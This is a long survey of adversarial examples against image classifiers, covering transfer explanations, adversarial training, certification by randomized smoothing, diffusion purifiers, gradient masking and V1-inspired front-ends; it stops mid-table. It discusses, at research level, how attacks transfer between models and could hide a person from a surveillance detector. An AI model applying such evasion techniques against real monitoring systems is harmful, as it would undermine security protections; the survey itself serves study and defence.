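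They tested the idea on handwritten 8s and 9s, using 5,900 images to train each victim and 5,900 different ones to train each surrogate. They trained a simple and a complex version of each type of classifier. The simpler versions were typically better surrogates, and attacks transferred better when the surrogate's gradients were more closely aligned with the victim's. The simpler versions also had smaller gradients and were harder to fool as victims, as the formula predicts.

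The formula does not say why the gradients of separately trained models should align in the first place.

### Similar weights

The oldest explanation follows from the linear account of adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that neural networks all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same training data. Because learning algorithms generalise, different samples of that data should produce similar weights and therefore similar gradients. If this is right, networks with different architectures should share weaknesses as long as they behave almost linearly.

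One test gave adversarial digits computed on a deep network to a linear classifier and to a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only near particular points and is therefore far from linear. When the linear classifier and the deep network were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. When the RBF network and the deep network were both wrong, they did so 54.3% of the time. Random choice among the nine wrong digits would give 11%.

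The difference between 84.6% and 54.3% supports the linear account. The RBF network's high agreement is harder to interpret. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this network was partly linear too, but some digits look alike, which would raise agreement between any two classifiers. They also accepted that their hypothesis did not explain every shared mistake.

Results on photographs fit the linear explanation less well. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, ten-step perturbations computed on ResNet-50 misled another convolutional network about five times as often as they misled a vision transformer. The gap should be much smaller if all three networks were close to the same linear classifier.

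### Fragile patterns in the data

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for the cause in the training data. A network trained only for accuracy uses any pattern that predicts the label, even one a person wouldn't notice. For a problem with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, they call a pattern f useful if it agrees with the label on average, meaning E[y·f(x)] is positive. A useful pattern is robust if this average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst change to each image that the budget allows. Otherwise it is fragile, and an attacker can reverse it with a tiny change. Two networks trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same fragile patterns, so a perturbation that reverses them should mislead both.

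To test whether such patterns exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looked wrong. For example, they took a photograph of a dog, chose the label "cat", and computed a small perturbation that made an ordinary network classify the photograph as a cat. They then stored the perturbed image, which still looked like a dog, with the label "cat". They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on these images alone, and tested it on clean photographs with correct labels.

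The experiment used two sets of new labels. In one, each image got a random label. In the other, each class had a fixed replacement, so all dogs, for example, became "cat". The table shows accuracy in per cent on clean test images for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and for a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
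| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed images, fixed new labels | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The version with fixed labels is more convincing, although its accuracy is lower. A network that had learned the visible shapes would classify every clean image of a dog as a cat and get almost every image wrong. The network could reach 43.7% accuracy only by learning something from the perturbations that also occurs in real images of cats.

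With random labels, the perturbation may make an image look very slightly more like its new class, which could leak a little information about visible shapes into the training set. Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh, who measured this leakage and found that it accounts for only a small amount of accuracy. They also cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial perturbations that do not transfer. A network trained on them did not learn to classify clean images. His result supports the link between useful patterns and transfer, but it also means some adversarial perturbations have another cause.

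On this account, the more an architecture learns the same fragile patterns as another network, the more vulnerable it should be to that network's perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-label images, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50. The architectures that then did better on clean test images were also misled more often by ResNet-50's perturbations when trained normally. Five architectures are a small sample, but a purely linear account gives no reason to expect this relationship.

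### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) had earlier measured how much two models' weaknesses overlap. The gradient is the direction that raises the loss fastest, but many other directions also raise it. They proved that at most 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of at least α with the gradient (or as many as there are dimensions, if that is fewer). An attacker who accepts a tenth of the steepest rise, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.1, can therefore choose among up to 100 such directions, some of which may also work on the victim model.

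In tests on two simple networks that read handwritten digits, an average of 44 perpendicular directions misled the surrogate, and 25 of these also misled the victim. Random mixtures of the directions misled the surrogate 99% of the time and the victim 89% of the time. With two convolutional networks, about 15 directions misled the surrogate, but only about two of these also misled the victim.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance from an image to the decision boundary, where a model's answer changes. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were closer to each other than to the image, even in random directions. The boundaries of two undefended networks were on average 0.32 apart in the adversarial direction, and the perturbations had an L2 size of 5, easily enough to cross both. However, a perturbation that size is equivalent to changing every pixel of the digit image by 18% of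 the brightness range, far more than a typical attack on photographs uses.

Later evidence for a shared space of directions is limited. *PubDef* (2023) computed 264 transfer attacks for each of three small photographs and checked whether the perturbations lay mostly in a few dimensions. It found some evidence that they did, but only for perturbations computed on adversarially trained models.

Nearby boundaries explain why a perturbation transfers, but not why separately trained models have nearly the same boundaries. Two further experiments by Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the data is the reason. In one, they computed a perturbation without any model, as the difference between the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7. It reduced the accuracy of a linear classifier from 98.2% to 39%, a simple neural network from 99.3% to 43%, and a convolutional network from 99.9% to 76%.

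In the other experiment, Tramèr and colleagues eliminated transfer between a linear and a quadratic classifier. When trained on ordinary 3s and 7s, each classifier misread more than 60% of the other's adversarial examples. They then changed two central pixels so that they had opposite signs in every 3 and equal signs in every 7. A linear classifier cannot use this pattern, but a quadratic one can, because the product of the two values is negative for a 3 and positive for a 7. Both classifiers were still easy to fool, but perturbations made for one no longer worked on the other. Training on the same data is therefore not enough for transfer if two architectures learn different patterns from it.

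### Features packed into overlapping directions

The newest explanation concerns how networks store what they learn. Many researchers think that a network represents each feature, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in the space of a layer's values. A layer with 384 values has room for only 384 perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more features if their directions overlap slightly and few features are active at once. This is called superposition. When the network reads the strength of feature j, it obtains

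$$a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i),$$

where a is the strength of each feature and v its direction. The sum is interference from the other features. Suppose 100 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1. An ordinary photograph activates only a few of them, so the interference is small. A perturbation that raises all 100 by 0.05 adds 0.5 to "cat", although it contains nothing that looks like a cat.

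*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small artificial networks became easier to attack as they packed in more features, but was cautious about applying this result to real networks. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with stronger attacks and 100 features in 20 dimensions. They also found that adversarial training made the networks pack in fewer features.

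Their evidence from a real network, ResNet-18, is less direct because nobody can yet adjust superposition in such a network and observe the effect. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a layer's values into separate features. At ResNet-18's last stage, they found an average of 126 active features for clean images and 351 for images perturbed in many steps. Interference would produce this increase, but so might any attack that pushes a network into an unusual state.

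Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested transfer directly. They trained small networks from different random starting weights on artificial data with more classes than dimensions. When the inputs for different classes were independent, each network arranged its features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs occurred together in pairs, 33% transferred. A pattern of correlations across all the classes forced the networks into nearly identical arrangements, and the rate rose to 98%. When there were as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed, even on the network for which they were computed.

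The same input perturbation can fool two models even if the internal arrangement of one is a rotated version of the other's. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) shows this with two networks that compute the same function but have internal values that differ by a rotation. Because the function is the same, any perturbation of the input has the same effect on both networks, but a perturbation added to the internal values of one usually fails on the other.

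Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on the real photographs in CIFAR-10 and narrowed the last layer before the classifier. With two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted well how an attack would affect the scores of classes it was not aimed at (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, so the overlaps explained little about the attacks. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

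They also found that stronger regularization compressed the network's internal values and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79, and they warn that it may create vulnerabilities. Demontis and colleagues found that stronger regularization increased robustness, at least for digits. Both results can be true, because a higher correlation means that interference predicts the attacks better, not that the attacks succeed more often.

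If superposition causes transfer, different architectures should share weaknesses when the data force them to arrange their features similarly. The 98% result does not test this because it compares networks of the same design. The mislabelled images do not show whether superposition is the cause either. Gorton and Lewis argue that the perturbations in those images contain interfering combinations of useful features, which would also let a new network learn from the images.

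### Same data, different training

A harder test for all these accounts keeps the data and the architecture the same and changes what the network learns to do. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary training on labels with three methods that need no labels. One trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same image, another to fill in hidden patches, and the third to remove noise. They then trained a linear layer on top of each network to obtain a classifier.

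Perturbations transferred well between three architectures trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when both were ResNet-50s. This is strong evidence against the idea that the data alone determine which weaknesses networks share. It is also a problem for the linear account, since all these networks ended up classifying the same images.

Li and colleagues also trained networks on images that contained only fragile patterns. On CIFAR-10, the worst of the four training methods kept 31% of its accuracy with the original images, compared with 79% for images that contained only robust patterns. They therefore call the fragile patterns shortcuts that are useful for one kind of training. This result narrows the explanation by Ilyas and colleagues but does not overturn it, because networks trained on labels still learn and share the fragile patterns.

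Architecture also affects how well perturbations transfer. *Defense That Attacks* found strong transfer between small and large versions of the same design, such as two sizes of vision transformer. It also found that adversarially trained networks rely on similar, recognisable parts of an image, which may be why perturbations transfer so well between them.

The most recent test suggests that what makes an adversarial example transfer also depends on the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared networks that distinguish real images from generated ones. For one attack, transfer depended more on whether the two detectors had the same underlying architecture, and for another, on whether they shared pretraining (general training before the specific task) and training data. A low success rate may therefore only reflect a poorly matched surrogate.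 The study did not measure gradients, so it does not show whether gradient alignment explains these results.

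## Training, certifying and testing robust models

Keeping a model secret gives it little protection, because separately trained networks share many weaknesses. Developers have to make the model itself harder to mislead and then check that they have succeeded. Checking is also difficult, and many published defences lost most of their reported robustness once other researchers attacked them more carefully.

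### Training on the worst case

The defence that has held up best is adversarial training. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, call it arguably the only reliable one, although it gives no guarantee. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss on clean images low. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss low on the worst perturbed version of each image:

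$$\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,y)}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y).$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the developer's.

In one training step, the program takes a batch of labelled images, perhaps 128. It holds the weights fixed and perturbs each image with a few steps of projected gradient descent. Then it holds the perturbed images fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights using the original correct labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. It discards the perturbed images because the updated network has slightly different weaknesses.

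Suppose a network's loss on a photograph of a robin is 0.02 when the photograph is clean and 4.6 when it is perturbed. Ordinary training would hardly adjust the weights for this photograph, since the network already classifies the clean version correctly. Adversarial training would adjust them much more because it uses the perturbed version.

Each attack step takes about as much computation as the weight update. With ten attack steps, adversarial training therefore takes about eleven times as much computation as standard training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of 3 to 30 times.

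They reduced the computation by doing most of the training on shrunken images with only one or two attack steps, followed by a short stage on larger images with three steps. In a trial with a smaller transformer and perturbations of up to 4/255, using one attack step in the first stage gave the same robust accuracy as using three (52.5%) with half the computation. Leaving out the final stage lowered robust accuracy to 39.3%. This method let them train a network of a billion weights on more than a billion captioned images, using about 12 times the computation of the previous best model.

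Larger networks helped mainly when there was more training data. A larger transformer beat a smaller one by 0.2 points when trained on ImageNet alone, and by 2.2 points when trained on a dataset about ten times as big.

### How robust the best models are

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists each model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. It ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy that AutoAttack or any other attack has produced. The table combines RobustBench's CIFAR results with two ImageNet results, one from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) and one that Wang, Li and colleagues measured themselves. CIFAR-100 consists of small photographs in 100 classes. Accuracies are in per cent.

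| Dataset and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best on RobustBench | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Best on RobustBench | 75.22 | 42.66 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Highest AutoAttack score on RobustBench | 78.80 | 62.12 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang, Li and colleagues | 83.9 | 71.0 |

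The most robust CIFAR-10 model dates from 2024 and still ranks first in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). Its developers added 300 million synthetic images to a training set of 50,000. Yet even on these tiny photographs, with only ten possible labels, an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 3% of the brightness range can make the model misclassify about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right.

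Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, the robust models were on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design. The gap was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, though many of those comparisons used a closely related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap was 14.0 points. A surveillance system would be less accurate on ordinary footage even if nobody ever attacked it.

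Combining a robust network with an ordinary one recovers some of the clean accuracy lost in robust training. On CIFAR-100, one such combination, MixedNUTS, has a clean accuracy of 83.08% and a robust accuracy of 41.80% against perturbations of up to 8/255. Its clean accuracy is eight points higher than the top robust model's, and its robust accuracy is less than one point lower.

The developer also has to choose a perturbation budget before training. Boytsov and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models for three budgets and attacked all of them with a budget of 8/255.

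| Budget in training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 95.2 | 15.2 |
| 4/255 | 92.2 | 32.6 |
| 8/255 | 84.8 | 43.6 |

These models had an additional front network, and the last column shows results from an attack that bypassed it. Training for a small budget reduces clean accuracy only slightly but leaves the model vulnerable to attacks that exceed that budget.

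### Guarantees from random noise

All these figures depend on how good the attacks are. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) treat accuracy under attack as an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might break more images. A certificate gives a lower bound. It is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the model's answer for a particular image.

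For one small network on the leaderboard, the lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy are close. Its developers proved a robust accuracy of at least 32.24% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.64%. However, the network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly, and exact proofs become impractical for large networks.

Randomized smoothing can certify a network of any size because it needs only the network's answers. The program makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most frequent label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, independently for each pixel value. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a guarantee for this vote. If the network gives the winning label to at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is above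 one half, then no perturbation with an L2 size below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, which is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%.

The proof rests on overlap. A perturbation moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, but if the move is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely coincide. In the worst case, all the copies with a different label lie on the side towards which the cloud moves. The winning share then falls to

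$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which reaches one half when the perturbation has size R.

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and a network labels at least 99% of the noisy copies "car", the guaranteed radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. After a perturbation of size 0.5, the network would still label at least about 91% of the noisy copies "car".

In practice the program can classify only a sample of copies, so it has to use a cautious estimate of p. If it classifies all of 1,000 copies as "car", p is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23. If it does the same for 100,000 copies, the radius is 1.90. Classifying so many copies of every frame in a video would take a great deal of computation.

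The guarantee also excludes even slight changes when they affect the whole image. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by 1/255 produces a change with an L2 size of 1.5, which exceeds the radius of 1.16. Changing every value by 4/255 gives a size of 6.1. More noise enlarges the radius for a given p, but it also makes the copies harder to recognise, which lowers p. At a σ of 0.5, the typical noise is half the brightness range, and developers have to train the network on noisy images for it to work at all.

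### Cleaning the image first

Purification leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to remove the perturbation before the image reaches it. DiffPure, the best-known diffusion purifier, adds noise to the image and then removes it in many small steps. As Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) explain in *TARO*, too little noise leaves part of the perturbation in place, while too much may remove details that the classifier needs.

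DiffPure's developers reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, close to that of the best adversarially trained models. A white-box attack on DiffPure needs the gradient through every denoising step, and storing all the intermediate values takes a lot of memory, so the developers used an approximate gradient instead. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites two later studies that put the robust accuracy at 46.84% and 45.83%.

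Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, avoided the approximation by storing only the image after each step and recomputing everything else as needed. Under their attack, this type of purifier had a robust accuracy of 45.69%. Averaging the classifier's outputs over 50 purified copies raised clean accuracy from 89.00% to 93.33% but lowered robust accuracy to 42.75%. Robust accuracy was 35.29% for a related purifier and 6.08% for one built on a different kind of generative model.

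The random noise causes a second difficulty, since the gradient comes out differently on every run. The usual answer is to average over several runs, a technique known as expectation over transformation:

$$g(x)\approx\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\nabla_x L\big(\theta,\,T_h(x),\,y\big),$$

where T_h(x) is the image after the h-th random purification. Suppose the true slope for one pixel value is +1, and the slopes from single runs scatter around it with a standard deviation of 5. A single run then has the right sign 58% of the time, and the average of 20 runs has it 81% of the time.

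Randomness can also make an attack look stronger than it is. If a tester counts an image as broken the first time any random run misclassifies it, some of those failures are due to chance. An earlier attack, DiffAttack, had reportedly reduced the purifier's accuracy to 46.88%. When Du and colleagues classified the attack's saved images again with fresh noise, the purifier got 55.49% right with one copy per image and 61.57% with 50.

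Two studies suggest that purifiers remove less of the adversarial perturbation than their name implies. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested an attacker who also knows the random numbers the defence uses, and concluded that these defences mostly rely on randomness to avoid the effective attack directions. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that purifiers rarely restore the network's response to the clean image and more often smooth or redirect the perturbation.

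Careful tests of purifiers remain rare partly because they require so much computation. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a successful attack that started from just 64 images took two days on two A100 graphics processors. Worst-case accuracy under the attack was 14.1%, although some of the errors may have come from the purifier's own randomness.

Wesego and Rooshenas's purifier, TARO, repeatedly adjusts an image to make it more likely under a diffusion model at several noise levels. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one version kept 88.27% accuracy against an attack with approximate gradients, but only 71.09% in a stricter test that computed gradients through the whole procedure. Another version, which adds a learned model of typical perturbations, kept 87.50% in the stricter test, well above any adversarially trained model. However, the developers ran this test themselves on 128 images, so given what happened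 with DiffPure, it would be wise to wait for an outside attack.

### When the gradient misleads

DiffPure's first result is an example of gradient masking, a wider problem in which the attack used to test a model fails because the model's gradients are misleading, so the model looks robust when it is not.

A trivial change to a classifier can make a gradient attack fail without making the classifier more robust. Suppose a classifier gives "car" a score of 5 and "person" a score of 2, which makes the probability of "car" about 95%. If a developer multiplies all scores by 100, every image keeps its label and the classifier is exactly as easy to mislead as before. But the probability of "car" now differs from 1 by only about 10⁻¹³⁰, so ordinary software rounds it to 1. The computed gradient of the loss is then zero, and a gradient attack leaves the image unchanged.

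AutoAttack guards against this failure. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images where the previous ones failed. The first two are versions of projected gradient descent that choose their own step sizes. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a ratio of differences between scores, which stays the same if every score is multiplied by 100. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes random square areas of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack.

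The package exposed many weak defences. RobustBench lists one from a leading conference in 2019 with a robust accuracy of 0.28% at a perturbation size of 8/255, and another from 2020 with 0.26%.

One sign of gradient masking is a black-box attack that succeeds more often than a white-box one, since the white-box attacker has all the same information and more. Croce and colleagues found that the black-box Square Attack lowered one model's accuracy by more than ten further percentage points after the gradient attacks had finished. When they reran it from 30 random starting points instead of one, robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

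Another check is to increase the budget until it no longer limits the attacker. With a budget of 1, which covers the whole brightness range, an attacker can replace any picture with any other, so no model can have robust accuracy above zero. If the model still classifies some pictures correctly at that budget, the attack has failed.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) ran a version of this check on two purifiers for software agents that read web pages. At a budget of 128/255, half the brightness range, the purifiers' accuracy on ten pages fell to 30% and 35%. The fall is reassuring, but accuracy should arguably have fallen further at such a large budget, which leaves some doubt about the attack. Running the standard attack for longer also lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 15 points, so the original test had stopped too early.

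Standard attack packages cannot reliably test every defence. RobustBench therefore excludes models with zero gradients, random behaviour or an optimisation loop that runs during classification, which rules out most purifiers. Testing the excluded models requires an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the particular defence. One common technique replaces a component that is hard to differentiate with a simple approximation when computing the gradient. For JPEG compression, the attack can treat the image as unchanged, because the compressed image is nearly the same as the original. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that this approximation works poorly on diffusion purifiers, which alter even clean images considerably.

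Adaptive attacks can also lower scores at the top of the leaderboard. MeanSparse is an add-on that suppresses small variations in a network's internal values. Added to the best CIFAR-10 model, it raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to it brought the figure down to 73.10%. The same thing happened with another CIFAR-10 model and on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-100, with the defended model ending up slightly below the original each time. The ImageNet entry with 62.12% also uses MeanSparse, and Bunzel gives only its AutoAttack score, so that figure is probably somewhat too high.

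### A score of 90.8% for a model that fails

Boytsov and colleagues found a much larger error by accident. They froze the weights of a trained classifier and placed a small denoising network in front of it. They then trained only the denoising network on perturbed images, with extremely small weight updates and for at most one pass through the data. This network barely changed the images, and accuracy on unperturbed images stayed the same.

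Boytsov and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without an added front end. Projected gradient descent at 8/255 reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 0%. With the front end, accuracy was 88% under the same attack and 75% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks, but Square Attack reduced it to 1%, which suggested gradient masking. The researchers then attacked the model using gradients computed as if the front end did not exist, and accuracy fell to 0%.

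Running all of AutoAttack on this model would have revealed the problem. To test whether the package could fail to reveal it, Boytsov and colleagues built three such models and had the system pick one at random for every query. Square Attack compares the results of successive queries, and random switching between models makes those comparisons unreliable. Accuracy under Square Attack was 74% with the switching, instead of 1%.

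The most misleading version used classifiers already adversarially trained with a perturbation budget of 2/255. Boytsov and colleagues tested it on 500 images at 8/255, adding attacks one at a time.

| Attack on the randomized ensemble | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 94.4 |
| Gradient attack with cross-entropy loss | 93.8 |
| Plus gradient attack averaged over random choices | 92.4 |
| Plus Square Attack | 90.8 |
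| Perturbations computed without the front ends | 18.2 |

From the first four results alone, the model would appear 17 points more robust than today's best, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The last result comes from a simple adaptive attack, in which the attacker computes perturbations on the classifiers alone and transfers them to the full system. This works because the front ends hardly change the image. The 18.2% is only an upper bound, so the true figure may be lower.

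Random choice alone does not defeat AutoAttack. When Boytsov and colleagues combined three different adversarially trained networks without front ends, AutoAttack reduced the ensemble's accuracy to between 29% and 47%, depending on the training budget. This was close to the average accuracy of the three networks when attacked separately. The misleading score arose only with both masked gradients and randomness.

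It remains unclear why this front end masks gradients so strongly. It has no rounding step, and a connection carries the image past its layers, which normally helps gradients flow. Boytsov and colleagues also looked for numerical faults. A developer could therefore build such a model without meaning to mask gradients. The budget check would have revealed the masking, since the model's measured accuracy stayed above zero even at a budget of 1. Defences that imitate the visual system also put extra processing in front of a classifier, so they need the same checks.

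### Changes outside the budget, and detectors

Robust accuracy applies only to the kind of change tested. Wang, Li and colleagues trained their largest model against L∞ perturbations of 4/255, then tested it against other kinds. Its accuracy was 70.4% against perturbations with an L2 size of up to 2, and 46.7% when the changes to all values could add up to 75, enough to turn 75 values from black to white. Robustness to one norm therefore carries over to others to some extent, but not reliably.

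Other changes are not limited by a norm. The DiffBreak attack makes broad, smooth changes and limits them by a measure of visual similarity. In Wesego and Rooshenas's tests on CIFAR-10, it reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0%, while their own purifier kept 90.10% accuracy on 64 images. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient, and mention shifts in position and colour as further cases. A printed patch is also outside the budget, because it can change a small area of the image by any amount.

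The figures are also for classifiers, while a surveillance system usually starts with a detector, and an attacker may need to remove only one of the detector's boxes. A detector can miss one of ten people in a frame, and this matters only if the missed person is the one at the gate.

The defences also need changes. In adversarial training, the developer must choose the goal of the inner attack, because hiding a person and causing a false detection of one require different perturbations. Randomized smoothing cannot use a simple majority vote, because noisy copies of a frame produce different numbers of boxes in different places. The program first has to match the boxes across copies and then combine them, for example by taking the median position of each edge. This gives a guarantee about where a box lies, but the developer still has to work out whether it is enough to ensure that the person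 is still detected.

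## Networks with a simulated visual cortex

Small perturbations that mislead a network seem to have little effect on people, so some researchers have tried to make networks process images more like the brain does. Most of these researchers imitate the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes.

### A correlation with monkey neurons

*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) compared 30 networks with recordings from 102 V1 neurons in macaque monkeys that were shown 450 pictures of textures and noise. For each neuron, the researchers fitted a weighted sum of the values in one layer of a network to the neuron's responses, then checked how well that sum predicted its responses to other pictures. Networks that predicted the responses better tended to stay more accurate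 under very weak white-box attacks (a correlation of 0.85).

The correlation does not show that resembling V1 makes a network robust. Robustness could instead cause the resemblance, since the three adversarially trained networks in the comparison predicted V1 better than all the others without being trained to imitate a brain. The correlation was still 0.73 without these three, so they don't account for all of it. A third property, such as a preference for coarse patterns over fine ones, could also produce both the resemblance and the robustness. Dapello and colleagues then ran a more direct test by building a model of V1 into ordinary networks.

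### Filters, cells and noise

The VOneBlock front-end replaces the first layers of a network. Its weights stay fixed while the remaining layers learn from labelled photographs in the usual way.

The first stage consists of 512 Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a patch of parallel light and dark stripes that fades out towards its edges:

$$G(u,v)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{u^2}{2\sigma_u^2}-\frac{v^2}{2\sigma_v^2}\Big)\cos(2\pi f u+\varphi).$$

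Here u is the position across the stripes and v is the position along them. The parameter f sets how narrow the stripes are, φ shifts them sideways, and the two σ values set the size of the patch. The filter responds strongly where the image has an edge or stripes of the same width and orientation. The researchers drew the orientations, stripe widths and sizes at random from distributions that neuroscientists had measured in monkeys.

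The second stage imitates two types of neuron. Half of the units are simple cells, which pass on positive filter responses and set negative ones to zero. The other half are complex cells. Each takes the responses a and b of two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart and outputs √((a² + b²)/2). If a is 3 and b is 4, the output is about 3.5. If the stripes in the image move so that a becomes 4 and b becomes −3, the complex cell's output does not change, while a simple cell that uses b drops from 4 to 0.

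The third stage adds noise, both in training and in use. A real neuron fires a different number of pulses each time an animal sees the same picture, and the variance of that number is roughly equal to its mean. The VOneBlock therefore scales its units' responses to match those of real neurons over 25 milliseconds, then adds noise whose variance equals each unit's response. The mean response on that scale is 0.324 pulses, and the noise at that level has a standard deviation of 0.57. The noise in a typical unit is therefore larger than the signal, so the later layers have to combine many units to recognise anything.

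### Gains under very small budgets

The table shows the results for ResNet-50 in per cent. The last column is the average over six white-box attacks. Two have L∞ budgets of 1/1020 and 1/255, and the other four use similarly faint changes under two other norms.

| Network | Clean images | Noise, blur, weather and similar | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.6 | 38.8 | 16.4 |
| Adversarially trained at 4/255 | 62.4 | 32.3 | 52.3 |
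| With V1 front-end | 71.7 | 40.0 | 51.1 |
| With V1 front-end, no noise stage | 74.3 | 41.5 | 20.5 |

The front-end matched adversarial training under these attacks, while reducing clean accuracy much less and avoiding the extra computation that adversarial training requires. It also made two other networks substantially more robust: AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and CORnet-S, whose layers correspond to areas of the visual cortex. The gain was clearest at the larger perturbation budgets, which reduced the accuracy of the ordinary versions of all three networks almost to chance.

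However, these budgets are tiny. A change of 1/1020 is a quarter of one brightness step, so saving the perturbed image to a file would normally undo it.

Because of its noise, this model had to be tested as carefully as the random purifiers. Dapello and colleagues wrote the noisy response as r + √r·z, where r is the response before noise and z is a random number drawn separately, so that the attack could compute gradients through the noise stage. They averaged ten gradients at each step. The model passed two checks for gradient masking, since accuracy fell to zero as the budget grew and attacks with more steps worked better. In another test at 1/255, a better step size and 128 gradients per step lowered accuracy only from about 29% to 26%.

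Most of the robustness depended on the noise. Removing it lowered accuracy under attack by 30.6 percentage points, whereas removing the complex cells lowered it by 4.5 and removing the simple cells by 2.0. But adding the same noise to the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50 produced less than half of the full improvement across attacks and image corruptions.

The full model kept more than half of its gain in robustness when it was trained with noise but attacked and tested without it. This suggests that the noise not only confuses the attacker but also forces the later layers to learn features that survive small disturbances. The models with and without noise predicted the responses of the monkeys' neurons about equally well, but the model with noise was far more robust. This is the best evidence against reading the original correlation as causal.

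### The wavelet comparison

In *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, Su and Kempe (2023) tested the V1 front-end at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, which is 8 and 32 times the two L∞ budgets in the original study. They put it in front of a small convolutional network and compared it with a wavelet scattering transform. The scattering transform is a fixed calculation that needs no fitting to recordings from monkeys. It filters an image at several scales and orientations, takes the size of each response, averages it over a small area, and repeats the filtering on the result.

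The two front-ends are more alike than the title suggests. The standard wavelet for images is almost a Gabor filter, and a complex cell essentially computes the magnitude of such a filter's response.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Fixed" noise has the same standard deviation for every unit, shown in brackets.

| Front-end | Noise | Clean | Projected gradient descent | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
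| V1 | As in neurons | 58.7 | 9.5 | 27.6 |
| V1 | None | 64.4 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Wavelet | Fixed (0.2) | 46.1 | 24.8 | 39.9 |
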